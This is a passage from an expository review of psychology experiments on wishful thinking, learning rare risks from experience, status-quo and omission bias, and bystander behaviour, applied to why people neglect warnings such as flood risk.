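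In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave participants arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, mostly to argue against them, and chose to read arguments from their own side when they could. The experiment shows in more detail how people defend an opinion, but it has the same problem, because someone who has thought about gun control for years may have found good objections to the opposing arguments and would naturally use them.

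In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan and three colleagues asked people only what a table of numbers showed. For example, a table might show that 200 of 300 patients who used a skin cream improved, as did 80 of 100 who didn't use it. More patients improved with the cream, but the rate was 67% with it and 80% without it, so the cream did worse. People who were good with numbers solved this kind of problem more often. When the same sort of table concerned a ban on carrying concealed handguns and its effect on crime, skill helped much more if the correct answer suited the person's politics. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that people who are good with numbers use that skill selectively, to protect what they already believe.

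Later studies have cast doubt on that conclusion. A large repeat of the experiment, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), found that people favored answers that fitted their politics, but it did not find good evidence that numeracy strengthens this tendency. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. Even the tendency to favor such answers could partly reflect prior beliefs, since people may suspect that they have misread a surprising table.

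In *Solution Aversion*, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014) proposed that people sometimes doubt a problem because they dislike its remedy. They tested this by varying the remedy rather than the evidence. In one experiment, Republicans read a forecast of global warming together with a policy for dealing with it. Many more of them accepted the forecast when the policy relied on the free market than when it relied on government regulation. Campbell and Kay also found that opponents of loose gun laws played down the danger from violent intruders when the proposed remedy was to loosen those laws.

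Solution aversion might explain some of what happened in Kerr County, where residents who dreaded noisy sirens had a motive to think the river less dangerous. Campbell and Kay's experiment has an advantage over the death penalty study because they assigned the remedies at random, so the groups should have begun with similar beliefs about the climate. But readers may also have inferred something about the source from the remedy. A person who thinks that advocates of regulation exaggerate problems will trust a forecast less when it comes with a proposal to regulate, even if she has no wish for the forecast to be wrong. An experiment could check this by attributing the forecast to one person and the remedy to another.

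Thaler's experiment on trust in news deals most directly with prior beliefs, because a Bayesian should learn nothing about the source from its messages. Participants thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source when it favored their party's position than when it opposed that position. The effect appeared on eight of nine political topics and was larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages about neutral topics, such as the latitude of the United States, was between these two levels. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and a preregistered plan (one filed before collecting the data) and got the same main result.

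On the topics where Thaler expected wishes to matter, participants also trusted false messages more than true ones. For someone who had guessed too high, a message reading "lower" was true and one reading "higher" was false. Participants tended to move their answers further from the average answer, although the messages had given them no good reason to change their answers at all.

### Electric shocks and lost money

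Party loyalty is a different motive from fear. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct tests of wishful thinking about danger, in five experiments with 1,714 people.

In the first experiment, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory wore an electrode on one wrist. The experimenters had adjusted the shock until each person rated it 7 to 9 out of 10 for pain. A striped patch flashed on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and participants had to say whether it tilted left or right. Before each flash, they learned which tilt was dangerous. If the patch tilted that way, they had a one in three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds; otherwise they were safe. Their answers did not affect the shock, but correct and well-judged answers could win them money. The dangerous tilt varied between left and right, so a general tendency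 to answer "left" could not produce the result.

Participants correctly judged 72% of the safe patches and 69% of the dangerous ones. Engelmann and colleagues use this gap as their measure of wishful thinking, since someone who wasn't thinking wishfully should be equally accurate on both. They found the gap again with 50 new participants. In the later experiments, held online, people stood to lose money.

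| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Threat | Gap in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one patch | Electric shock | 4 |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one patch | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 17 |
| 3 | 426 | Overall tilt of eight patches | Losing £1 | 4 |
| 4 | 407 | Whether most of 100 dots were red or blue | Losing £1 | 8 |
| 5, losses | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Losing £0.50 | 14 |
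| 5, gains | 300 | Tilt of one patch | Missing a gain of £0.50 | −5 |

Across the first four experiments, people were right 78.1% of the time when the pattern was safe and 69.8% when it was dangerous. If half the patterns were safe, they would have answered "safe" about 54% of the time. The first experiment also measured beliefs, which moved less. Shock patterns appeared half the time, and participants put the chance that they had seen one at 48.6% on average.

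Engelmann and colleagues checked two other explanations for the bias. The first was that some participants thought their answers controlled the losses. But the 81% who correctly said afterwards what had caused the losses showed about the same bias as the rest. The second was that fear made people careless. If so, they should have been more accurate when nothing was at stake than they were on average across safe and dangerous patterns. They were slightly more accurate in one experiment and equally accurate in another. Fear should also have reduced accuracy most on easy patterns, where people could tell that they were in danger, but the reduction was smallest on those patterns.

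### Ambiguity and pay

Before testing the role of pay, Engelmann and colleagues wrote down what would happen if people traded comfort against accuracy, as in Brunnermeier and Parker's theory. The gap between a person's beliefs in the safe and the dangerous case would be

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ).

Here Z is how bad the shock is, q is the chance of receiving it after a dangerous pattern, and σ is how much the person suffers from anticipating it. M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is how hard it is to fool oneself, which increases as the evidence gets clearer. Wishful thinking should therefore increase with the size of the threat and decrease with clearer evidence and a larger prize.

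The prediction about clear evidence held in all four experiments that tested it. People's wishes seem to affect their judgment most when they can't quite tell what they saw. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 2 points for the easy patches and about 8 for the hardest.

The results did not support the other two predictions. Raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made people more anxious but did not significantly increase the gap. In the second experiment, the gap was 16.6 points when a correct answer could earn 10 pence and 17.0 points when it could earn £8. People took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder for the larger reward, but they were just as biased. Engelmann and colleagues estimate that wishful thinking in the £8 condition cost people about 87 pence on average when the pattern was dangerous. They cite similar results from outside the laboratory, including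 a study in which payments of up to $50 for accuracy did not correct football fans' optimism about their team.

Larger prizes reduced wishful thinking only where extra effort could produce better evidence. In the fourth experiment, people could study the dots for up to 40 seconds, long enough to count some or all of them. Participants who said they sometimes counted were less wishful when the prize was larger. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias. Those who never counted were right 73% of the time, and a larger prize did not make them less wishful. But people chose whether to count, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

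The homeowner in the previous section's example convinced herself that the flood risk was just high enough to justify buying protection. Engelmann and colleagues' participants don't seem to have weighed the consequences of their beliefs so precisely. The researchers suggest instead that people can fool themselves effortlessly up to a limit set by the evidence, but not beyond it. If so, higher stakes will make people more realistic only if they lead them to find out more. A homeowner who stands to lose her house may hire a surveyor, but if no one can tell her more about the river, she may stay as hopeful as before.

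Participants in these experiments could not prevent the shock or the loss, but people can act on most real warnings. The economic theories predict the most wishful thinking when people cannot prevent the harm, so the results may not apply to someone who can buy a pump before a flood. Engelmann and colleagues propose testing whether the bias shrinks when people can pay to avert the harm.

Most participants were wishful to some degree, but some leaned the other way and saw danger too often. Scores from the two halves of each person's trials had a correlation of about 0.5, so these seem to be lasting differences between people and not just noise. People who reported more anxiety tended to be more wishful, perhaps because they have a greater need to believe they are safe, although this link was weak.

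### Gains, and good news about other people

The fifth experiment compared losses with gains. Half the participants started with £16 and lost 50 pence whenever one tilt appeared. The other half started with nothing and gained 50 pence whenever the good tilt appeared. Over 32 trials, both groups could expect to finish with £8, but only the people facing losses showed wishful thinking. Participants who could gain money were about 5 points more accurate when the patch meant no gain than when it meant a gain.

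Engelmann and colleagues suggest that these people were hedging. If you report missing the gain and turn out to be right, you may at least collect the prize for accuracy. In line with this, the pessimism was small and not statistically significant among people who described themselves as risk-seeking. The result may also explain why earlier experiments disagreed, since most offered gains. One found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks, another found none, and a third found pessimism.

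People also seem to respond differently to a danger to themselves than to sad news about the world. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, Thaler (2022) used his method for testing trust in news with more than 1,500 people. The questions covered topics including five-year survival among children with a certain leukemia, infant mortality, global poverty and deaths in armed conflict. If people trust news more when it supports a pleasant belief, participants should have trusted a message more when it meant that more children survive.

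People did not trust good news more than bad news. They rated it 0.2 percentage points *less* likely to be true, with a standard error of 0.7, so any sizable effect is unlikely. The same method did detect bias elsewhere. People gave 5.3 points more trust to news that favored their party and 8.5 points more to news that they had done better than expected on the experiment's own questions. Thaler also checked whether optimists and pessimists were canceling each other out, and found no sign of it.

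This is a problem for the idea that people believe whatever makes them feel better. Hardly anyone can do much about infant mortality, so theories of comforting beliefs predict much wishful thinking about it, as with the levee in the previous section. Thaler concludes that people don't adopt a belief only because it is pleasant. It must also, for example, protect their self-image, help them persuade others or concern their own welfare. Unlike a warning that your house will flood, a warning about a flood in another country may not concern your own welfare. If people ignore it, indifference is a likelier reason than wishful thinking.

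### The dispute over optimistic updating

A well-known line of research seemed to show that people take in good news about their own future and ignore bad news. Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan (2011), in *How Unrealistic Optimism Is Maintained in the Face of Reality*, asked people to estimate their own chance of suffering misfortunes such as Alzheimer's disease or robbery. Participants then learned how common each misfortune was and made a second estimate. They changed their estimates more when the average risk was lower than their first guess than when it was higher.

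Punit Shah and colleagues (2016) objected that unbiased people could produce the same pattern. Suppose two women learn that the average risk of a disease is 30%. The first had put her own risk at 50% because she thought that was the average, so she sensibly lowers it by 20 points. The second already knew the average but had put her own risk at 10% because no one in her family has had the disease, so she sensibly stays at 10%. An experimenter who compares only their first guesses with the average will record that each was wrong by 20 points, and that the first accepted good news while the second ignored bad news.

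Some people must also be right that their risk is above average, and they would create the opposite impression. But for many harms a small group carries much of the risk, so most people really are below average, and the errors don't necessarily cancel out.

In 2017, Neil Garrett and Sharot replied to the earlier criticism with further tests in which, they argued, the bias survived. Jason Burton and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism Where There is None*, then found the same lopsided updating for events that are neither good nor bad. Wishful thinking can't explain that result, which suggests that the method itself creates at least some of the pattern. Engelmann and colleagues point to a more basic weakness in the original studies, which did not randomly vary whether the news was welcome. It therefore seems best not to rely on these studies as evidence that people ignore warnings. The objection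 applies much less to the shock experiments, because the same tilt is dangerous on some trials and safe on others.

### When two explanations fit the same evidence

The same evidence about a danger often supports different conclusions under different theories. High flood marks on a bridge might mean that the river is dangerous, or that a dam that no longer exists once held the water back. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, Qiao (2026) studied 193 students at Purdue University to learn how wishes affect people faced with such evidence.

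A computer chose one of two carts at random, then chose either Urn X or Urn Y from that cart at random. The student saw one ball from the chosen urn and had to give the probability that the ball came from Urn X. In one version, each urn held 20 balls. Cart A had 14 purple balls in Urn X and 5 in Urn Y, and Cart B had 7 in Urn X and 17 in Urn Y. If the student sees a purple ball, the chance that it came from Urn X is 74% if the cart was A and 29% if it was B. She doesn't know which cart was chosen, so she should average the two, giving more weight to Cart B because it has more purple balls, and answer about 49%.

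Some people instead choose the explanation that fits best and ignore the other. They would decide that the ball came from Cart B and answer 29%. If they preferred Urn X, they could switch to Cart A and answer 74%. People who average the two explanations can't reach the answer they want as easily.

Qiao gave students a reason to hope for Urn X by paying them about 13 cents more when the computer had chosen it. This raised their estimates for Urn X by 1.7 percentage points overall. The increase was 8.4 points among the 33 students who mostly relied on the best-fitting explanation, and a statistically insignificant 0.5 points among the 132 who mostly averaged across explanations. If this applies to dangers, someone who averages would be harder to fool about the bridge, because she would keep some belief in each account of the flood marks.

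The result is new and depends partly on how Qiao sorts the students. With less restrictive assumptions about their errors, he counts 63 people as relying on one explanation, and the effect among them falls to 4.9 points. He also expected a larger effect when the two explanations fitted almost equally well, but the data did not clearly show this. The students were hoping for a gain, so the small overall effect suggests that wishful thinking about gains does sometimes occur.

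Qiao describes a 2025 study by Hu and Papadokonstantaki in which people received feedback about themselves. They favored good news most when they knew how accurate the feedback was, and not at all when its accuracy was ambiguous. This seems to be the opposite of the result with the striped patches, but the ambiguity was of a different kind. A blurred pattern is hard to make out, while feedback of unknown accuracy is easy to read but hard to evaluate. News about one's abilities also isn't a threat of harm. Qiao also describes a 2026 study by Avtar and Ballyk, which found that people shifted their beliefs about where a message came from in whichever direction flattered them.

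How soon people expect to learn the truth may also matter. In a 2022 experiment by Christoph Drobner that Qiao cites, people gave more weight to good news than to bad when they did not expect to learn the truth soon, but weighed both equally when they expected to learn it immediately. If the same is true of danger, people would think more wishfully about warnings for the distant future than about warnings for tonight. But people in the shock experiment thought wishfully even though they had only seconds to wait.

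### What is firm and what is fragile

The best-supported finding is that wishes can change beliefs even when prior opinion cannot explain the change. Two quite different methods support it, Thaler's messages and Engelmann and colleagues' patterns, and both teams repeated their main result with new participants. The link between wishful thinking and unclear visual evidence is also fairly well supported, because it appeared in three different tasks. The evidence for a difference between losses and gains is weaker, because only one experiment compared them directly.

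The card experiments are suggestive but small. The classic political studies reliably show that people defend their opinions, but they provide little evidence about why. Claims about who is most biased need particular caution, as the problems with motivated numeracy show.

Some of the older evidence from the previous section has also weakened. Kunda cited experiments on people who argue against their own opinions. A large group of laboratories recently repeated the standard version of these experiments and did not find that free choice made the difference. Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When replication fails*, agree that this doesn't disprove the underlying theory, since the replication tested only one way of studying it. Still, it makes the tranquilizer result that Kunda cited harder to interpret.

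The effects are also modest. If people give a welcome message a 54.5% chance of being true and an unwelcome one 45.5%, their wishes have multiplied or divided the odds by about 1.2. The woman in the previous section's example divided hers by four. Dividing the odds by 1.2 once would lower a 10% estimate of danger to about 8.5%, which changes what someone should do only if the cost-loss threshold lies between the two figures. Doing so after each of ten warnings would divide the odds by about six and lower the estimate to below 2%. None of these experiments followed people through repeated warnings about a single danger, so they don't show whether small biases add up in this way.

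## Laboratory experiments on rare events and inaction

A homeowner may neglect a flood risk even if she has no wish to believe the river is safe. She may have learned from twenty years without a flood to expect none this year, or she may just keep doing what she did last year. Psychologists have studied both possibilities with small gambles and hypothetical decisions.

The experiments on gambles began with a puzzle about low-probability, high-consequence risks, which are dangers that are unlikely in any given period but would do very great harm. The best-known theory of how people choose between risks implies that they should be too careful about such dangers. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published this theory, called prospect theory, in 1979. In it, people don't multiply an outcome by its probability p, as the cost-loss rule does. They multiply it by a decision weight w(p), which is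 larger than p when p is small. For losses, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of the theory has

w(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ),

where δ is about 0.69 for a typical person. A 1% chance then has a weight of about 4%, and a 10% chance has a weight of about 17%. The theory also assumes that doubling a loss makes it feel slightly less than twice as bad. Putting the two together, a homeowner who is told that her flood risk is 1% would pay up to about 2.6% of the possible loss for full protection, although on average the protection saves her only 1%.

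Researchers infer these weights from people's choices, so a weight of 4% means that the homeowner chooses as if the chance were 4%, not that she believes it is. Such overweighting could explain why the same person buys both insurance and lottery tickets, but it does not easily explain why nearly 800,000 people live in the danger zone around Vesuvius despite volcanologists' warnings and cash offers to move. Hertwig and Wulff discuss this case in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk*.

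### Learning the odds by sampling

In most experiments on prospect theory, the experimenter tells people the odds. Outside the laboratory, people often have to judge the odds from experience alone. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two situations using 100 students in Haifa. Half read a description of each gamble. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons on a screen, one for each option. Clicking a button showed one outcome drawn at random from that option, and students could click as often as they liked, for free, before choosing one option to play for real money.

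Four of the six problems offered a choice between a sure amount and a gamble:

| Sure option | Gamble | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Lose 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | 72% | 44% |
| Win 3 | 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Win 3 | 80% chance of winning 4 | 36% | 88% |

The problem in the top row resembles a decision about whether to take a precaution. Paying 3 points avoids a 10% chance of losing 32, so C/L is 9.4% and the precaution is barely worth taking. Most students who read the odds paid, but most who sampled outcomes instead did not. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

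Wishful thinking can't explain the whole pattern. It should have drawn the students who sampled to the gamble with a rare prize of 32, but only 20% of them took it. They gave little weight to rare outcomes, whether good or bad.

One reason is that the students didn't sample much. The median student drew 15 times per problem, or about seven times from each option. Seven draws have a 48% chance of missing an outcome that occurs 10% of the time. Across the problems, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied. In the problem with the possible loss of 32, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

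Students also seemed to rely more on what they had seen last. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into halves and checked which option looked better in each. The second half predicted 75% of the choices, while the first half predicted 59%. Relying on recent draws would make people neglect rare events even after many draws, because a rare event probably hasn't happened recently.

### Twenty quiet years

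A laboratory participant can get another observation in a second by clicking a button, but a resident has to wait a year for another observation of a river's yearly flood. Suppose a severe flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, and many people each watch a different river for 20 years. About 82% of them will see no severe flood (0.99^20), about 16.5% will see exactly one, and about 1.7% will see more.

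If people each treat the frequency they have seen as the true risk, 82% will estimate it at zero and nearly everyone else at 5%. Their average estimate will be correct because the high estimates balance the zeros. But if they vote on a precaution that costs 0.5% of the loss it would prevent, 82% will vote against it, even though the true risk makes it worthwhile. Neighbors on the same river have seen the same floods, so they are likely to be complacent or alarmed together.

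Twenty years without a disaster should change a careful person's estimate of the risk very little. Suppose she starts out thinking the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. The chance of 20 years without a disaster is 82% under the higher risk and 98% under the lower one, so Bayesian updating reduces her probability for the higher risk only from 50% to about 45%. Reducing it to 10% would take about 243 years without a disaster.

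Even professionals may lack enough experience to judge a rare event. Hertwig and Wulff consider a seizure that follows 2 in 10,000 vaccinations against measles, mumps and rubella. A doctor would have to give about 23,000 vaccinations to have a 99% chance of seeing one. Parents who read about the seizure may give it too much weight, while their doctor, who has never seen one, gives it too little.

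### What causes the gap

The Haifa experiment had only 25 students in each group for each problem, but many others have repeated it. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The average description-experience gap was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when people chose between a sure thing and a gamble, and about 7.5 when both options were risky. In choices with a sure option, the gap was larger for rarer events. Paying people according to their choices made no detectable difference.

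Small samples were the largest cause. When people could stop whenever they liked, they failed to see at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials. People relied more on their later draws only when they decided for themselves when to stop. Forgetting doesn't explain this recency effect well, because people required to take a set number of draws usually had more to remember but didn't show it. Wulff and colleagues suggest that people may stop when a draw settles their choice, which would make their last draws agree with it. A resident can't decide when the river's record ends, so the recency effect may not apply to her.

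Sampling error explains only part of the gap between choices based on descriptions and choices based on experience. Wulff and colleagues looked at trials in which people happened to see outcomes about as often as the true probabilities implied, and a gap remained in five of the six problems that had enough such trials. But it is less clear that people who sample give too little weight to the frequencies they see. Of the published analyses, 12 found underweighting and 14 found overweighting.

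Klingebiel and Zhu (2022) argue in *Sample decisions with description and experience* that part of the remaining gap is reasonable. Suppose a manager can earn $2 million for certain or launch a product that would earn either $12 million or nothing. The launch is better on average if its chance of success exceeds 16.7%. If she knows that the chance is exactly 20%, she should launch. If she has instead seen one success in five launches by other firms, the frequency is also 20%, but the true chance might be below 16.7%. If she started with no opinion about the chance of success, she should now be 26% confident that the sure option is better.

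Klingebiel and Zhu separated this uncertainty from the effect of experience by adding a group who read a summary of a sample without drawing it themselves. This group gave rare outcomes less weight than people who read exact probabilities did, and people who drew the sample gave them less weight still. So both uncertainty and personal experience seem to matter. People who worked from samples also chose the option with the higher average payoff more often, so giving rare outcomes less weight than people who know the odds do isn't always a mistake.

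In the usual sampling experiment, participants who never see the loss of 32 don't know that it exists, whereas residents who have heard a flood warning know that a flood is possible. Klingebiel and Zhu cite experiments in which people learned what all the outcomes could be, and these found little underweighting, or even overweighting, of rare outcomes. The 20-point gap is therefore a poor guide to how people respond after a warning.

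Experiments that combine warnings with experience are more relevant. Hertwig and Wulff review several, including a 2008 study by Greg Barron, Stephen Leider and Jennifer Stack, in which a warning influenced people less if they had already had safe experiences than if they received it at the start. Hertwig and Wulff conclude that experience often outweighs description when people have both. If so, a warning about a river will most influence people who have just moved nearby. Long-time residents may discount it even if they understand and believe it.

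Experience can also make people too cautious. If one bad outcome leads someone to avoid an activity altogether, they never have the good experiences that would correct their impression. Researchers call this the hot-stove effect, after a cat Mark Twain described that sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too.

### Estimates and choices that seem to disagree

People sometimes say that a danger is more likely than it is, but choose as if it were less likely. In a 2009 experiment by Greg Barron and Eldad Yechiam, participants repeatedly chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 15% chance of losing 20. Both options meant an average loss of 3 points. Participants estimated the chance of the large loss at about 25% on average. At that probability the gamble would lose 5 points on average, so they should have avoided it, yet they mostly chose it.

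If people really do overestimate rare events yet give them too little weight when they choose, persuading them that a disaster is likely may not make them prepare. *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events* (Szollosi, Liang and colleagues, 2019) reports the same result in three experiments but offers another explanation. It also examines how each person's answers changed from round to round. The rounds were unrelated, yet only 23% of participants gave estimates that showed no sign of looking for a pattern. On average, people thought another large loss unlikely for about five rounds after the last one, and then increasingly likely as more rounds passed without a loss.

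A hypothetical participant shows how this could produce the result. Over 20 rounds, she puts the chance of the large loss at 10% in 14 rounds and at 60% in the other six, an average of 25%. The gamble is worth taking whenever the chance is below 15%, so she takes it in 14 rounds, or 70% of the time. Her average estimate seems to conflict with how often she gambles, but each choice fits her belief at that moment, and her mistake is thinking she can tell when the loss is coming.

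In the experiments, 83% of participants gambled less often when they thought the loss was more likely. They also remembered roughly how many large losses they had seen, so they had noticed them. This supports Szollosi and colleagues' explanation but doesn't prove that each choice was right given the person's estimate. Someone who gambles 90% of the time when she thinks the chance of a loss is 20%, and 60% of the time when she thinks it is 50%, responds to her beliefs but still takes too many risks. When researchers paid for accurate estimates as well as good choices, the estimates came closer to 15%, but people gambled more.

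It is unclear whether people who have just suffered a disaster become more or less careful. Participants in these experiments thought another loss unlikely right after the last one. But Hertwig and Wulff cite a study in which drivers were less likely to speed for about two months after a severe collision. The results may differ because drivers learn something about their own driving from a crash, and because a crash is more frightening than losing 20 points in an experiment. Either way, asking people once how likely a flood is won't show whether they expect it soon enough to prepare.

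### Keeping what is already in place

People may also fail to prepare because preparing means changing something. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, tested this by varying which option was already in place. One question asked people to imagine inheriting money from a great-uncle and choose how to invest it. Some read that they had inherited cash, while others read that much of the money was already in one of the investments and could be moved with almost no taxes or fees. People tended to favor an investment more when it was the existing one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found a substantial status quo bias in faculty members' choices of health plans and retirement programs.

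Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original questions in two preregistered experiments with 311 and 316 Americans. They found strong support for the bias in three of the questions, about a budget, an investment portfolio and jobs at a college, but not in the fourth. The effect seems real, at least in imaginary decisions, though not in every situation.

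Sticking with the current option may also be sensible because changing can take time, effort or money. Suppose two health plans are equally good, but changing plans takes a day of paperwork and means finding a new doctor. People who start with either plan should keep it, so their staying is not evidence of bias. The inheritance question largely removes this problem by making the change almost free. Records of real health plans are harder to interpret because an observer can't see how much each person values her doctor.

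People may also favor an existing arrangement because they reasonably take its existence as a sign that it is good. The great-uncle may have known something about investing, and a town that has never had sirens may have had good reasons. Assigning participants at random to different versions of the story doesn't rule out this explanation, because they could still learn something from the uncle's choice. It would be better to tell participants that the uncle picked the investment by tossing a coin. If they still favored it, they couldn't be relying on his judgment.

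Waiting can be rational too, if people will learn something in the meantime. Suppose a danger has a 30% chance of being real. If it is real, it will eventually cause a loss of 50 unless someone takes a precaution that costs 10. The expected loss without the precaution is 15, so the cost-loss rule favors paying now. But suppose a study will show within a year whether the danger is real, and that a real danger has only a 5% chance of striking before then. Someone who waits will pay for the precaution only if the study shows she needs it, so her average cost is 3.6, which is less than the 10 she would pay by acting now. The cost-loss rule doesn't account for this option because it compares acting now only with never acting.

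This defense of waiting depends on someone doing the study. If nobody has commissioned one, or if people ask for another whenever one is finished, there is no reason to expect that waiting will lead to a better decision. It therefore helps to ask people who want to wait what result would make them act and when they expect to have it.

### Harm from acting and harm from doing nothing

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people about vaccinating an imaginary child when the vaccine could be fatal. Many were reluctant even when the vaccine was much less likely to kill the child than the disease it prevented. For example, if the disease would kill 10 children in 10,000 and the vaccine 5, refusing the vaccine doubles the child's risk of death. Ritov and Baron call this omission bias, the tendency to treat harm we cause by acting as worse than similar or greater harm we allow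 by doing nothing.

People were even more reluctant to vaccinate when they learned that the vaccine's deaths occurred among a group of vulnerable children, although the overall risk was the same. Ritov and Baron point out that it is normally wise to find out whether a child is vulnerable before vaccinating, but in this case no test could show it. Officials could make the same mistake by postponing a precaution until they have information that nobody can get.

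Judgments about other people show a similar pattern. In a story from a 1991 paper by Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron, a tennis player hopes his opponent will eat something that makes him ill. Many readers thought it worse for the player to recommend the food than to keep quiet while the opponent chose it, though he wanted the same result in both cases. *Omission bias*, a preregistered study with 313 participants, replicated the result of one of the 1991 experiments.

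Not everyone would call this a bias. Many moral philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and someone who agrees may refuse to endanger one person to save others. That argument is weaker for the vaccine, because the same child faces both risks and presumably cares more about surviving than about what would kill her. It is stronger for an evacuation, because the people who die on the road may not be those the flood would have killed.

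Suppose a flood has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people, and evacuating the area will probably kill two frail hospital patients. Evacuation saves eight lives on average, but there is a 99% chance that no flood comes and the patients die unnecessarily. An official with a strong omission bias will do nothing. The bias gives her much less reason to reject a precaution that harms nobody, such as a river gauge.

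Status-quo bias and omission bias usually favor the same choice, since doing nothing usually leaves things as they are. But sometimes people have to act to keep what they have. If a homeowner's flood insurance ends unless she renews it, attachment to the current arrangement gives her a reason to renew, while a preference for doing nothing makes her more likely to let it lapse. An experiment comparing automatic renewal with renewal by request could help separate the two biases.

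### Dangers that have never happened

Hertwig and Wulff distinguish four situations, in which people have a description of a risk, experience of it, both, or neither. They say research on the description-experience gap doesn't address the last. A danger that has never happened doesn't fit neatly into any of the four. Someone may have described it in detail, but without a probability that others accept. People also have experience of a sort, from years in which nothing happened, but those years may be a poor guide to the risk if the technology or the town has since changed.

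Readers can therefore easily draw opposite conclusions from these experiments about whether the public worries too much or too little. People overweight small probabilities when they read about them, which suggests too much worry. But participants in those experiments had no reason to doubt the stated odds, while people who hear that an unprecedented disaster has a 1% chance may reject the figure. Other participants ignored outcomes they hadn't seen, which suggests too little worry, but most of them had never been told that the rare outcome was possible.

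The experiments also used much higher probabilities and much smaller stakes than real disasters involve. The rare outcomes in the Haifa experiment had a 2.5% to 20% chance of occurring, and the largest possible loss was worth 64 cents. The gap grew as outcomes became rarer, so it might be larger still for a disaster with a 0.1% chance. But people may think harder when their lives are at stake.

Experience is least informative about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Nobody could look back on human extinction, so everyone who examines the record will find that it has never happened, whether the risk has been high or low. People who rely on that record may feel safe even without wishful thinking, and waiting longer cannot give them the experience that would correct them.

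## Experiments on warning and responding in groups

A resident who hears that the river is dangerous can look at what her neighbors are doing. If she considers warning them, she also has to think about what they will say about her if no flood comes. Psychologists have studied both situations, mostly with small emergencies and hypothetical warnings.

### Smoke in a waiting room

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) asked male students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. After a few minutes, smoke began to come through a wall vent. The experimenters waited six minutes to see whether anyone would leave to report it. Some students were alone, some sat with two assistants told to ignore the smoke, and others sat in groups of three real participants.

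| Who was in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students (75%) |
| One student and two assistants who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students (10%) |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, and had ignored the others, someone would have reported it in 98% of the groups. Students who stayed in the room often said afterwards that they had thought the smoke was something harmless, such as steam.

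A psychology textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, attributes the result to pluralistic ignorance. Each person assumes the others know something and looks to them for information, but the others are just as unsure and are doing the same.

Suppose a student thinks there is a 50% chance that the smoke means fire. He assumes that another person would look calm 90% of the time if there were no fire, but only 30% of the time if there were one. If he sees two calm people and treats them as independent witnesses, he should divide the odds of fire by nine, which lowers his estimate to 10%. This would be sensible if the others had examined the smoke and judged it harmless. But if they are hiding their worry while they wait to see what he does, they will look calm whether or not there is a fire, so he should stay at 50%.

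The students may instead have expected someone else to report the smoke. This doesn't fit those with the two assistants very well, since they could see that nobody was getting up. They may also have suspected a fire but feared looking foolish. Their later statements that they thought the smoke was steam suggest that their beliefs had changed, but they also had a reason to say so, because it justified staying in a smoky room for six minutes.

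### When other people make help more likely

The smoke experiment was small. The difference between students who were alone and those who were with the assistants is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. But there were only eight groups of three, so the difference between those groups and the lone students could be partly due to chance.

Many later experiments have found that a person is less likely to help when others are present, which psychologists call the bystander effect. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined the results of these experiments in *The Bystander-Effect*. According to the review in *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, they found a weaker effect when people thought the situation was dangerous or when an attacker was present. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* draws the stronger conclusion from the same analysis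 that the effect disappears in violent or dangerous emergencies, and that the presence of others can even make people more likely to step in. It also cites security camera footage of public violence in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom, which showed at least one bystander intervening in about nine out of ten incidents.

The footage is consistent with the bystander effect. If each of ten people has a 25% chance of helping, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them helps is 94%. That is higher than the 75% chance that a lone student would report the smoke. But the groups in the smoke experiment seem to have been less likely to produce even one report than a person alone, which is more worrying for a town waiting for someone to raise the alarm.

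The difference may be that a fight is easy to recognize, whereas smoke from a vent could be several things. The review of street harassment research cites a study in which people thought mild violence was less serious when more passengers were around. A flood risk is more like the smoke, because a resident can't see it directly and may take her neighbors' uninsured houses as a sign that they have looked into the risk.

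### The fear of crying wolf

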